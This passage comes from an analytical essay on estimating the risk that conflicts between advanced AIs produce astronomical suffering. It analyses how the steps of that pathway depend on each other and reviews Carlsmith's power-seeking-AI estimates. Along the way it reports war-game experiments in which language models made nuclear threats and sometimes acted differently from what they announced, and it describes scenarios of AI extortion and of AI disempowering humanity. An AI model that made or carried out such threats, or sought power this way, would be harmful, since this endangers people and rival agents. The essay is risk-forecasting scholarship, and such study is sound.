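
which is more than eight times the 1.6% that independence would give. The correlation between any two steps is only 0.36.

Almost all of the 13% comes from disorderly worlds. Seeing the first step happen should raise an observer's probability of living in a disorderly world from 50% to 80%, and seeing the second, to 94%. The conditional probabilities of the six steps are therefore about 50%, 68%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%, rather than 50% each.

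The AI safety researcher Nate Soares made a similar objection to a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied six conditional steps to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from AIs that seek power. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that if one or two surprising steps have already happened, an underlying force probably caused them and will make the remaining steps likely too. Carlsmith replies that a good argument includes such a force as a separate premise. If campaigning skill determines a politician's success at every stage of an election, a forecaster should first estimate how likely the politician is to be skilled, and then add the chance of winning without skill.

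In the example, this means first estimating the chance of a disorderly world, then multiplying the probabilities of the steps within each kind of world and adding the results. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a forum reference page, similarly points out that a real disaster can depend both on conditions that must all hold and on alternatives, any one of which is enough.

Carlsmith also doubts that all the factors are correlated. The difficulty of aligning AI, for instance, seems to have little to do with when powerful AI arrives or how well society responds. For such cases, the most plausible link Carlsmith could find was in our knowledge, since one group of thinkers might turn out to be right about AI in general, and several of their predictions would then come true together. The conflict pathway clearly has such a link, because much of the case for threats, incompatible commitments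 and execution treats AIs as game players who calculate the payoff of each move. If that describes advanced AI poorly, several steps could become less likely at once, even if the events themselves are unconnected.

Engineers have long worried about common causes, which can disable a system and its backups together. Such causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, according to *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025), a NASA conference paper. Suppose that six safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and that a tenth of those failures come from a single cause that disables all six. The chance of losing all six is then about 1%, compared with one in a million if they failed independently. A seventh safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. Similarly, if one cause drove every step of the conflict pathway, adding a seventh step would barely reduce the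 overall probability.

However, Jones is describing identical units, and recommends building safeguards from different technologies so that they don't all fail together. The six steps are very different. A flood can disable six pumps, but it is hard to think of one event that would make an AI care about suffering, break off its negotiations and give its rival the resources of a galaxy. A common cause is more likely to affect a few of the steps, and it may make some more likely and others less likely.

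### Good alignment supplies a target but may prevent the conflict

Suppose that developers are good at alignment in half of all possible worlds. In that half, there is a 90% chance that some powerful AI cares about suffering and a 10% chance that bargaining fails. In the other half, the figures are reversed. Each step averages 50%, so independence would give 25%, but the joint probability is only

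0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%

A forecaster can account for this dependence with the chain rule, by estimating how often bargaining fails in worlds that contain a caring target. Those worlds are 50% of the total, and bargaining fails in 18% of them, so both conditions hold in 9% of all worlds.

There are good reasons to expect negative dependence here. Developers who can give an AI a stable concern for suffering can probably also keep it from becoming spiteful or reckless. Clifton suggests that an AI could learn from biased human behaviour to be more aggressive than the humans would want, which better alignment should prevent. Clifton also proposes writing a manual for human overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in an AI. Developers who align their AI better might well use such a manual too.

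But Haven's good alignment doesn't make Quarry reasonable, and even two well-designed systems can make incompatible commitments in a negotiation. If alignment reduced the failure rate only from 70% to 30%, instead of from 90% to 10%, the joint probability in the example would be 17%.

Alignment may also connect other steps. If all developers use the same successful methods, Haven faces fewer indifferent rivals, so a caring target and a threat of suffering become less likely to occur together. If alignment fails and a single indifferent AI takes over, there is neither a rival nor a target, which makes the first two steps positively dependent.

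### Stronger commitments can make threats more common

An AI that can reliably commit itself can make a threat that others believe, can lock itself into a demand before its opponent does, and will follow through if the opponent refuses. The ability to commit could therefore make it more likely that AIs make threats, enter incompatible commitments and carry out their threats, all together. Clifton warns that total losses from conflict could rise as a result. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise holds that the ability to commit can cause conflict as well as prevent it.

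Some experimental evidence supports this. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play 21 games against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Games in which both sides were highly credible escalated faster. Only 27% of 285 conditional threats led the opponent to de-escalate. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced their level of violence at times.

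These results don't show what superintelligent systems would do. Every game had a winner, which gave the models a reason not to yield, and Haven may not have that reason. The model that made the most threats was also less consistent in doing what it had announced, so when commitments aren't binding, a system that often makes threats won't necessarily carry them out.

There are two objections to assuming positive dependence here. One is that targets have more reason to give in when they can see that a threat is binding. In the earlier model of this effect, the chance of a refusal followed by execution is 9% whether threateners follow through 10% or 90% of the time. If each rate holds in half of all worlds, both steps have an average probability of 50%, and multiplying these averages would wrongly give 25%. So more reliable execution can make executed threats rarer, provided that targets can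 judge that reliability correctly and are willing to yield.

The other objection is that commitments also help agents avoid conflict. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes connecting AI agents to tools such as escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until both sides have done their part. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes research on games in which players first commit to using only some of their possible moves. Giving up a threatening move can persuade the other player to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by cheating no matter what the other does, so a one-sided promise is not enough, but cooperation can be stable if each player's promise depends on the other's.

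Whether commitments help or harm may depend on what is preventing a deal. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites research in which agents can spend resources to simulate one another before acting. Simulation lets them cooperate if distrust is the only obstacle, but it can leave them worse off by making new threats possible. The positive link between making threats and carrying them out therefore seems fairly strong, while the ability to make commitments could make bargaining failure either more or less likely.

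### Rushed competition

If several developers are racing, two or more may produce powerful AIs at about the same time, before anyone has found a way for those AIs to inspect one another. Competition would then make both a multipolar world and bargaining failure more likely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that rivals may hand decisions to AI systems to gain an advantage, which could make conflicts start faster and grow larger.

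Time pressure strongly affected how the models played in Payne's games. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to three quarters. One model that had seemed passive in open-ended games was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. A rushed negotiation between AIs might therefore go very differently from the unhurried ones in most experiments.

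A rush can matter to the total even if it is fairly unlikely. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith's post about the 2021 report, argued that if there is at least a 10% chance that AIs capable of seeking power arrive by 2035, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do, that case alone contributes 5%, which was Carlsmith's estimate of the entire risk. The commenter said an early arrival would leave less time for research, for warnings and for governments to react. Carlsmith disputed the 50% and doubted that an early arrival would mean very fast progress afterwards. The commenter accepted that whether AIs try to deceive people probably doesn't depend on the date.

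The same arithmetic applies to conflict. If rushed worlds have a 10% probability and all six steps happen in a fifth of them, they add 2 percentage points to the total probability, however safe the other worlds are. Rushed competition makes bargaining failure more likely, but its effect on the whole pathway is much less clear because it could make other steps less likely. A race could end with one AI disarming its rivals within weeks, which would rule out the first step. Rushed developers may also be worse at alignment, so perhaps no AI would care about suffering. And an early conflict would be less likely to reach astronomical scale.

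### Threateners avoid stubborn targets

Threats and refusals should be negatively dependent, because a threatener who wants to profit picks targets likely to give in. Alice, for example, threatened only timid people, who comply 90% of the time, and not stubborn ones, who comply 10% of the time.

That example assumed that Alice could always tell who was timid. Suppose instead that she judges each person correctly 80% of the time. The people who seem timid then comply 74% of the time, so if she threatens only them, 13% of the whole group receive a threat and refuse it, up from 5%. If she is right only 70% of the time, even the people who seem stubborn comply 34% of the time, which is just enough to make threatening them worthwhile. She then threatens everyone and half of them refuse, so this modest loss of accuracy removes the protection completely.

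Powerful AIs might be much better judges than Alice, especially if they can inspect each other, but weak targets would also have strong reasons to look stubborn. This pair probably has the clearest negative dependence on the list. Its strength depends on how well threateners can detect false stubbornness and whether they choose their targets before they commit.

### Worse threats give more reason to settle

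Haven has more reason to reach a deal if the threatened suffering would be astronomical than if it would be brief, so the fourth and sixth steps should be negatively dependent. Suppose half of all threats are small, with a 40% chance of being refused and a 10% chance of causing astronomical suffering if carried out. The other half are enormous, with a 10% chance of being refused and a 90% chance of causing astronomical suffering if carried out. Multiplying the average chances, 25% and 50%, gives 12.5%, but the correct figure is 6.5%.

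The weak point is that a crueller threat gives Quarry no direct reason to be careful, as in the earlier game of demands for 40 or 60 asteroids. If Quarry expects an enormous threat to succeed, it may also demand more, which makes Haven more likely to refuse. Haven might also find an enormous threat harder to believe.

Higher stakes don't reliably make language models more cautious either. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) asked eight models to advise countries in 76 invented crises. Some versions added that the country's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was one possible response. With these additions, three of the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons more often. The study can't separate the effect of the danger from that of mentioning a strike. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs for only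 43% of the crisis prompts.

### Which common causes could dominate

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* suggests looking for conditions that make many s-risks more likely or more severe, because individual scenarios are so speculative. Such conditions could be common causes of the six steps. The table includes a fourth candidate, a world in which creating suffering takes few resources.

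| Common cause | Probably makes likelier | Probably makes less likely | Could go either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ability to commit | Threats of suffering, execution, astronomical scale | None clearly | Several powers, bargaining failure |
| Rushed competition | Bargaining failure | A target that cares, astronomical scale | Several powers |
| Good alignment | A target that cares | Threats of suffering, bargaining failure, execution | Several powers |
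| Suffering takes few resources to create | Threats of suffering, bargaining failure, execution | None clearly | Astronomical scale |

Low resource needs may be the most important cause of positive dependence, because they can make three consecutive steps more likely. Cutting the cost of pressing the button from $500 to $50 led Alice to threaten everyone instead of half the group, and raised the refusal rate from 10% to 50%. Suppose she also carries out refused threats 20% of the time at $500 and 50% of the time at $50, much as players in the laboratory game punished more often when it cost them less. The chance that she makes a threat and carries it out is then 1% at $500 and 25% at $50. If the two prices are equally likely, the average is 13%, whereas multiplying the average probabilities of the three steps gives only about 8%. The effect of low resource needs on scale is less clear, since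 Quarry could use less hardware to make the same threat.

A general tendency towards aggression is a weaker candidate, because evidence from current models supports it only weakly. Jensen and colleagues found that no model was equally forceful across questions about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the crises, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate 58% of the time and chose to use nuclear weapons 1.9% of the time, both the highest rates of any model. GLM-4.7 threatened nuclear force most often, in 22% of its answers. How often a model makes threats is therefore a poor guide to how often it would carry them out.

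In the example of orderly and disorderly worlds, reversing one or two steps can push the joint probability below the independent figure. If five steps still have an 80% probability in disorderly worlds and 20% in orderly ones, but a caring target has a 20% probability in disorderly worlds and 80% in orderly ones, every step still averages 50%. The joint probability falls from 13% to 3.3%, which is about twice the independent figure. Reversing a second step lowers it to about 0.9%, which is below the independent figure. A single reversed step lowers it to 0.016% if no AI in a disorderly world cares about suffering and at least one AI in every orderly world does.

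Someone who doesn't know whether the dependence between the steps is positive or negative has a reason to estimate a higher total than independence would give. With six steps at 50%, independence gives 1.6%. Negative dependence can lower that by at most 1.6 percentage points, because a probability can't fall below zero, but positive dependence can raise it by up to 48. A forecaster torn between the 13% example and the 0.016% example should average them, weighting each by how plausible it seems. The average is above 1.6% as long as the 13% example gets a weight of more than about 12%. This doesn't determine the weights, and someone with a good argument for strong negative dependence could reasonably go below 1.6%.

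The answer depends largely on whether any powerful AI cares about suffering in the worlds where bargaining goes worst. If rushed developers all fail at alignment, the wars in those worlds are between AIs indifferent to suffering, so none has a reason to threaten it. If even one developer succeeds, its AI may have to bargain with several rivals that can commit to threats and lose little by carrying them out.

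## Missing routes, repeated chances and biased step estimates

Multiplying the six conditional probabilities gives the probability that all six steps happen. The probability of the conflict pathway may be higher, because an AI might threaten to cause suffering and carry out the threat even if one of the steps doesn't happen, and because many pairs of AIs might each get a chance to do so. Forecasters can also misjudge the individual probabilities, even if they correctly account for how the steps depend on each other.

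### Steps an AI could skip

A step is unnecessary if astronomical suffering could happen without it. A case that skips the step still belongs to the conflict pathway if one AI system threatens another with suffering and carries out the threat. Otherwise the suffering has a different cause, and the probability of that case shouldn't go into the total.

| Step | A case without it | Is it still the conflict pathway? |
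|---|---|---|
| 1. Several AI systems hold comparable power | A much weaker AI with secure defences threatens a stronger one | Yes |
| | A single dominant AI threatens humans who have no AI of their own | No, because the target is neither an AI nor a group using one |
| 2. At least one cares about suffering | The threatener wrongly believes that its target cares | Yes |
| 3. A rival threatens to create suffering | A spiteful AI creates suffering without demanding anything | No, the cause is malice |
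| | Two AIs fight over territory, and the minds that run their weapons suffer | No, the suffering is a by-product |
| 4. Bargaining fails | The threatener starts the suffering before the target answers, or after it has paid | Yes |
| 5. The threatener carries out the threat | Haven pays, and Quarry uses the asteroids for computations that happen to be painful | No, the suffering is a by-product |
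| 6. The suffering is astronomical | Many smaller executions reach the threshold together | Yes |

Bargaining failure is probably the step that suffering can most easily occur without. Quarry might run some of the minds before making its demand, to prove that it can. An automated system might mistake Haven's acceptance for a refusal. The two systems might reach a deal only after a thousand years of talks, with the minds suffering throughout. In each case someone carries out a threat of suffering, but a forecaster who counts only failed bargains would miss it.

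The remedy is to estimate these routes separately and add them, without counting any case twice. If the six steps together have a probability of 0.25%, early demonstrations add 0.03% and mistaken beliefs about the target add 0.02%, the total is 0.3%. Every route that counts includes a threat of suffering, so the total can't exceed the probability that any AI ever makes such a threat. Someone who puts that probability at 2% can't reach a total above 2%, however many routes they find.

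In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) treats missing routes in much the same way. Carlsmith calls the product of the six premises' probabilities a lower bound, since someone might build a dangerous AI without a strong incentive, for example out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to the 5% estimate for such cases, but leaves out disasters with a different cause, such as AIs that give the wrong people power.

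### Many agents and many chances

The story of Quarry and Haven has one threatener and one target. A group of n agents contains n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 50 agents form 1,225. Suppose that each pair has a 0.1% chance that one agent carries out a threat of suffering against the other. If the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one execution is

1 − 0.999^1,225 ≈ 71%

If one shared cause determines the outcome for all the pairs, the chance stays at 0.1%. The two answers differ by a factor of about 700, even though the chance for each pair is the same in both cases.

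The expected number of executions is also the same, about 1.2. With independent pairs, most futures contain between zero and three executions. With a shared cause, 999 futures in 1,000 contain none and one contains 1,225. If all executions cause equal suffering, the expected suffering doesn't depend on how the pairs are related, but the probability of an s-risk does.

The truth is probably between these extremes. Suppose executions are possible in only 10% of futures, and each pair in those futures has a 1% chance of one. The average chance per pair is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one execution is now about 10%. Adding more agents would barely raise it, because it can't exceed the 10% chance that executions are possible at all.

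The effect of repetition therefore depends on why someone doubts a step. If bargaining between superintelligent AIs fails only through bad luck, a thousand pairs of AIs will probably include one that fails. But a thousand pairs are hardly more dangerous than one if such AIs have a reliable way to avoid failure. The forum commenter who thought that 10 to 100 AIs would make blackmail likely was implicitly assuming that failure is a matter of luck.

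Many of the 1,225 pairs may also be harmless. If five of the 50 agents would threaten suffering and ten others care about it, only 50 pairs contain both a threatener and a target. If the 0.1% applies only to those pairs, the chance that at least one threat is carried out is about 5%. Additional agents can make each pair safer by offering trade or by punishing extortion together. But doubling the number of agents from 50 to 100 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so the risk per pair would have to fall to about a quarter to keep the total risk constant.

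Each pair gets more chances over time. A constant 0.01% chance of an execution per century adds up to 63% over a million years, if the centuries are independent. If the chance instead halves every century, perhaps because agents settle their borders and sign treaties, the total never exceeds about 0.02%. A constant chance over a million years seems hard to defend for agents that can learn and make lasting agreements, unless they keep meeting new rivals.

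With many agents, a forecaster also has to follow a single threat through all the steps. Among 50 AIs, it may be nearly certain that at least one threatens to cause suffering and nearly certain that some negotiation fails, but the failed negotiation might be about trade between two other AIs. If each threat has a 5% chance of being refused, and a refused threat has a 10% chance of being carried out, then a single threat has a 0.5% chance of being refused and carried out. With a hundred independent threats, the chance that this happens at least once is 39%.

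Estimates of other AI risks can also leave out repeated chances. Alex Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which is based on Carlsmith's six premises, assumes that only one artificial general intelligence is ever invented. Bates acknowledges that this would badly misdescribe the risk if containing one system doesn't mean people can contain the next.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning. Yudkowsky revisited the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, after Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

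Yudkowsky argues that forecasts like this usually combine three mistakes. People fail to imagine a world where the earlier stages have already happened, they overlook other ways of reaching a stage, and they avoid extreme probabilities. The last mistake lets a sceptic make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. Even forecasters who know to condition on earlier stages may adjust too little, because imagining that Trump has won four times changes their minds less than watching it happen.

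The example is weaker evidence than it first appears. If Silver had used the markets' 74% for the last two stages combined and kept 50% for each of the first four, his overall estimate would have been only 4.6%. Raising it much further would have required higher probabilities for the early stages too. Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial probability might have been reasonable. One surprising nomination also can't show that forecasts made in stages are usually too low.

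Defenders of the method reply that the chain rule is a theorem, so only the probabilities put into it can be wrong. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected to the word "fallacy", saying it lets critics dismiss an estimate for having stages without finding a mistake in it. One quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used stages all the time.

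Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and several commenters found the criticism unhelpful or unfair. But one of them gave a good example of why conditioning is hard. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, that might be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nine of the ten later problems less likely.

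The same applies to the conflict pathway. Whatever made an AI threaten to cause suffering, such as a binding commitment, probably also makes it more likely to carry out the threat, so anyone who still pictures an ordinary AI when estimating the probability of the fifth step will probably estimate too low.

A forecaster who pulls every estimate towards the middle can make the product too high as well as too low. If the right estimate for each of six steps is 95% but the forecaster says 80%, the product falls from 74% to 26%. If the right estimate for each is 5% but the forecaster says 20%, the product is about 4,000 times too high. The conflict pathway may contain both kinds of step, so we can't tell from this habit alone whether the pathway's published estimates are too low.

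Dividing survival into yearly chances can make a disaster look likely in the same way. Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. A 99% chance sounds reasonable for a year the forecaster knows nothing about, but multiplying a hundred of these chances gives a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance of disaster.

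The calculation for 50 AIs has the same weakness. A 0.1% chance per pair sounds cautious but gives an overall chance of 71%, while a one-in-a-million chance per pair gives only 0.12%. Hardly anyone could claim to know which of the two per-pair figures is closer to the truth.

Harms's example comes from a reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who used five stages to estimate the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%. The blogger had heard of the fallacy and answered that each estimate already assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms thinks that trying to do this doesn't guarantee success, and also objects that the five stages leave out slower ways for humans to lose control. The blogger's answer is a fair defence against the charge of multiplying unconditional probabilities, but only arguments about AI can settle whether the conditional ones are right.

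### Carlsmith's premises as a test

Other people have answered the questions in Carlsmith's report, so readers can compare estimates made in stages with direct ones. In 2023 the company Good Judgment put these questions to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each probability in the table assumes the earlier premises are true.

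| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AIs that make plans and understand power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Making such AIs safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
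| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' overall probability for all six premises was 1%, five times the product of their medians. Bates found a smaller gap in a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

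In all three comparisons, multiplying the stage estimates gave a lower number than asking for the overall probability directly, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the product of a group's medians or averages can differ from its overall answer even if every member is consistent. Bates's direct question also allowed for catastrophes that skip a step. The gap also doesn't show which number is more accurate. The comparisons make a modest downward bias plausible, but they give little support for a hundredfold correction.

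Carlsmith accepts that forecasters may not fully assume the earlier premises when estimating later ones, and may avoid high probabilities. But he argues that forecasting the conclusion directly, or from very few premises, can hide how much must happen for it to be true. A bias in one method doesn't make another method better, and some events do have many requirements. Carlsmith also reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again reached about 5%. This is a weak check, as he admits, since someone who has spent months on the six-premise version will probably remember its answer when choosing the new probabilities.

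Carlsmith's own estimate also rose from 5%, which Soares had called much too low, to above 10% by May 2022. Using low estimates for every premise gives a total of about 1%, and using high ones gives about 40%. Carlsmith reports that even the central estimate varies between about 1% and 10%, depending on mood and which considerations come to mind. Small shifts in how plausible each premise feels can easily produce that tenfold change, because it takes an average factor of less than 1.5 per step.

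### Why gloomy reviewers don't make the steps dependent

Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for its six premises. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, compares their answers. For 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, the correlation across reviewers was positive, meaning that reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to do the same for the other. If the sign of each correlation were an independent coin toss, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

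The post warns readers to put almost no trust in that figure. The 15 correlations aren't independent, because they come from the same few people. The analysis also left out one anonymous reviewer and divided Soares's broader answers equally among several steps. This equal division gives one pessimistic reviewer similarly high numbers for several steps, which would help produce positive correlations.

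Even if reviewers' estimates for different steps were reliably correlated, that wouldn't show that the steps depend on each other in the world. If Carlsmith gave high answers to all six questions when he felt pessimistic and low ones when he felt optimistic, his answers would be strongly correlated although nothing about AI had changed. The reviewers also estimated the probability of each step given the earlier ones. If they did this well, their answers already include any dependence, and adjusting the product for it would count it twice.

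The correlation does matter when someone combines several people's opinions. A commenter on Bates's essay imagines Aida, who gives each of six steps 10%, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%. Someone who trusts them equally should average the totals and get 47%. Averaging their answers to each step first gives 54.5% per step, which multiplies out to only 2.6%.

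Seeing the first step happen should also make this person trust Bjorn more. Bjorn expected it with 99% confidence and Aida with 10%, so the weight on Bjorn's view rises from 50% to 91%. The probability of the second step also rises, from 54.5% to 91%. This is the link through our knowledge that Carlsmith found most plausible. The update is reasonable only to the extent that the two views rest on evidence. If Aida and Bjorn differ only in temperament, neither deserves that much trust in the first place.

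### Typical and expected probabilities

Bates used the survey to study uncertainty about the steps. The survey removed Carlsmith's 2070 deadline and assumed that someone builds an artificial general intelligence. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%.

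Low products are common because a high answer can't cancel a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves the result unchanged. The essay's headline estimate of 1.6% is a geometric mean, an average that describes a typical result when results differ by large factors. The ordinary average of the same products is about 9.6%.

A simplified version of the conflict pathway shows why the difference matters. Suppose that each of the six steps has a true probability of either 10% or 90%, that both are equally plausible, and that learning one tells us nothing about the others. This gives 64 equally plausible combinations, and the median and geometric mean of their products are both about 0.07%. But each step has an average probability of 50%, so the probability that all six happen is 1.6%, more than 20 times as high. Someone who used the median to set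 betting odds against the pathway would therefore offer far too generous odds.

Suppose instead that the six true probabilities are either all 10% or all 90%. The typical value, measured by the geometric mean, is still 0.07%, but the actual risk, measured by the expected probability, rises seventeenfold to 27%.

Picking each answer from a different respondent treats the steps as unrelated, and Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when they are related. In a later discussion, Bates compared the results with those from keeping each respondent's answers together.

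| | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed at random | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Mixing the answers nearly halves the ordinary average. For someone who trusts all respondents equally, 17.3% is the better estimate of the probability, more than ten times the headline figure. But it is an average of opinions from people who chose to answer a survey about AI risk, so it may still be far from the truth.

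Bates doesn't insist on the 1.6% figure and thinks any single average hides the most useful information. In the simplified conflict pathway with unrelated steps, more than half of the 1.6% comes from the one combination in 64 in which every step has a 90% probability. Bates therefore recommends putting more effort into finding out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world, and preparing a different strategy for each.
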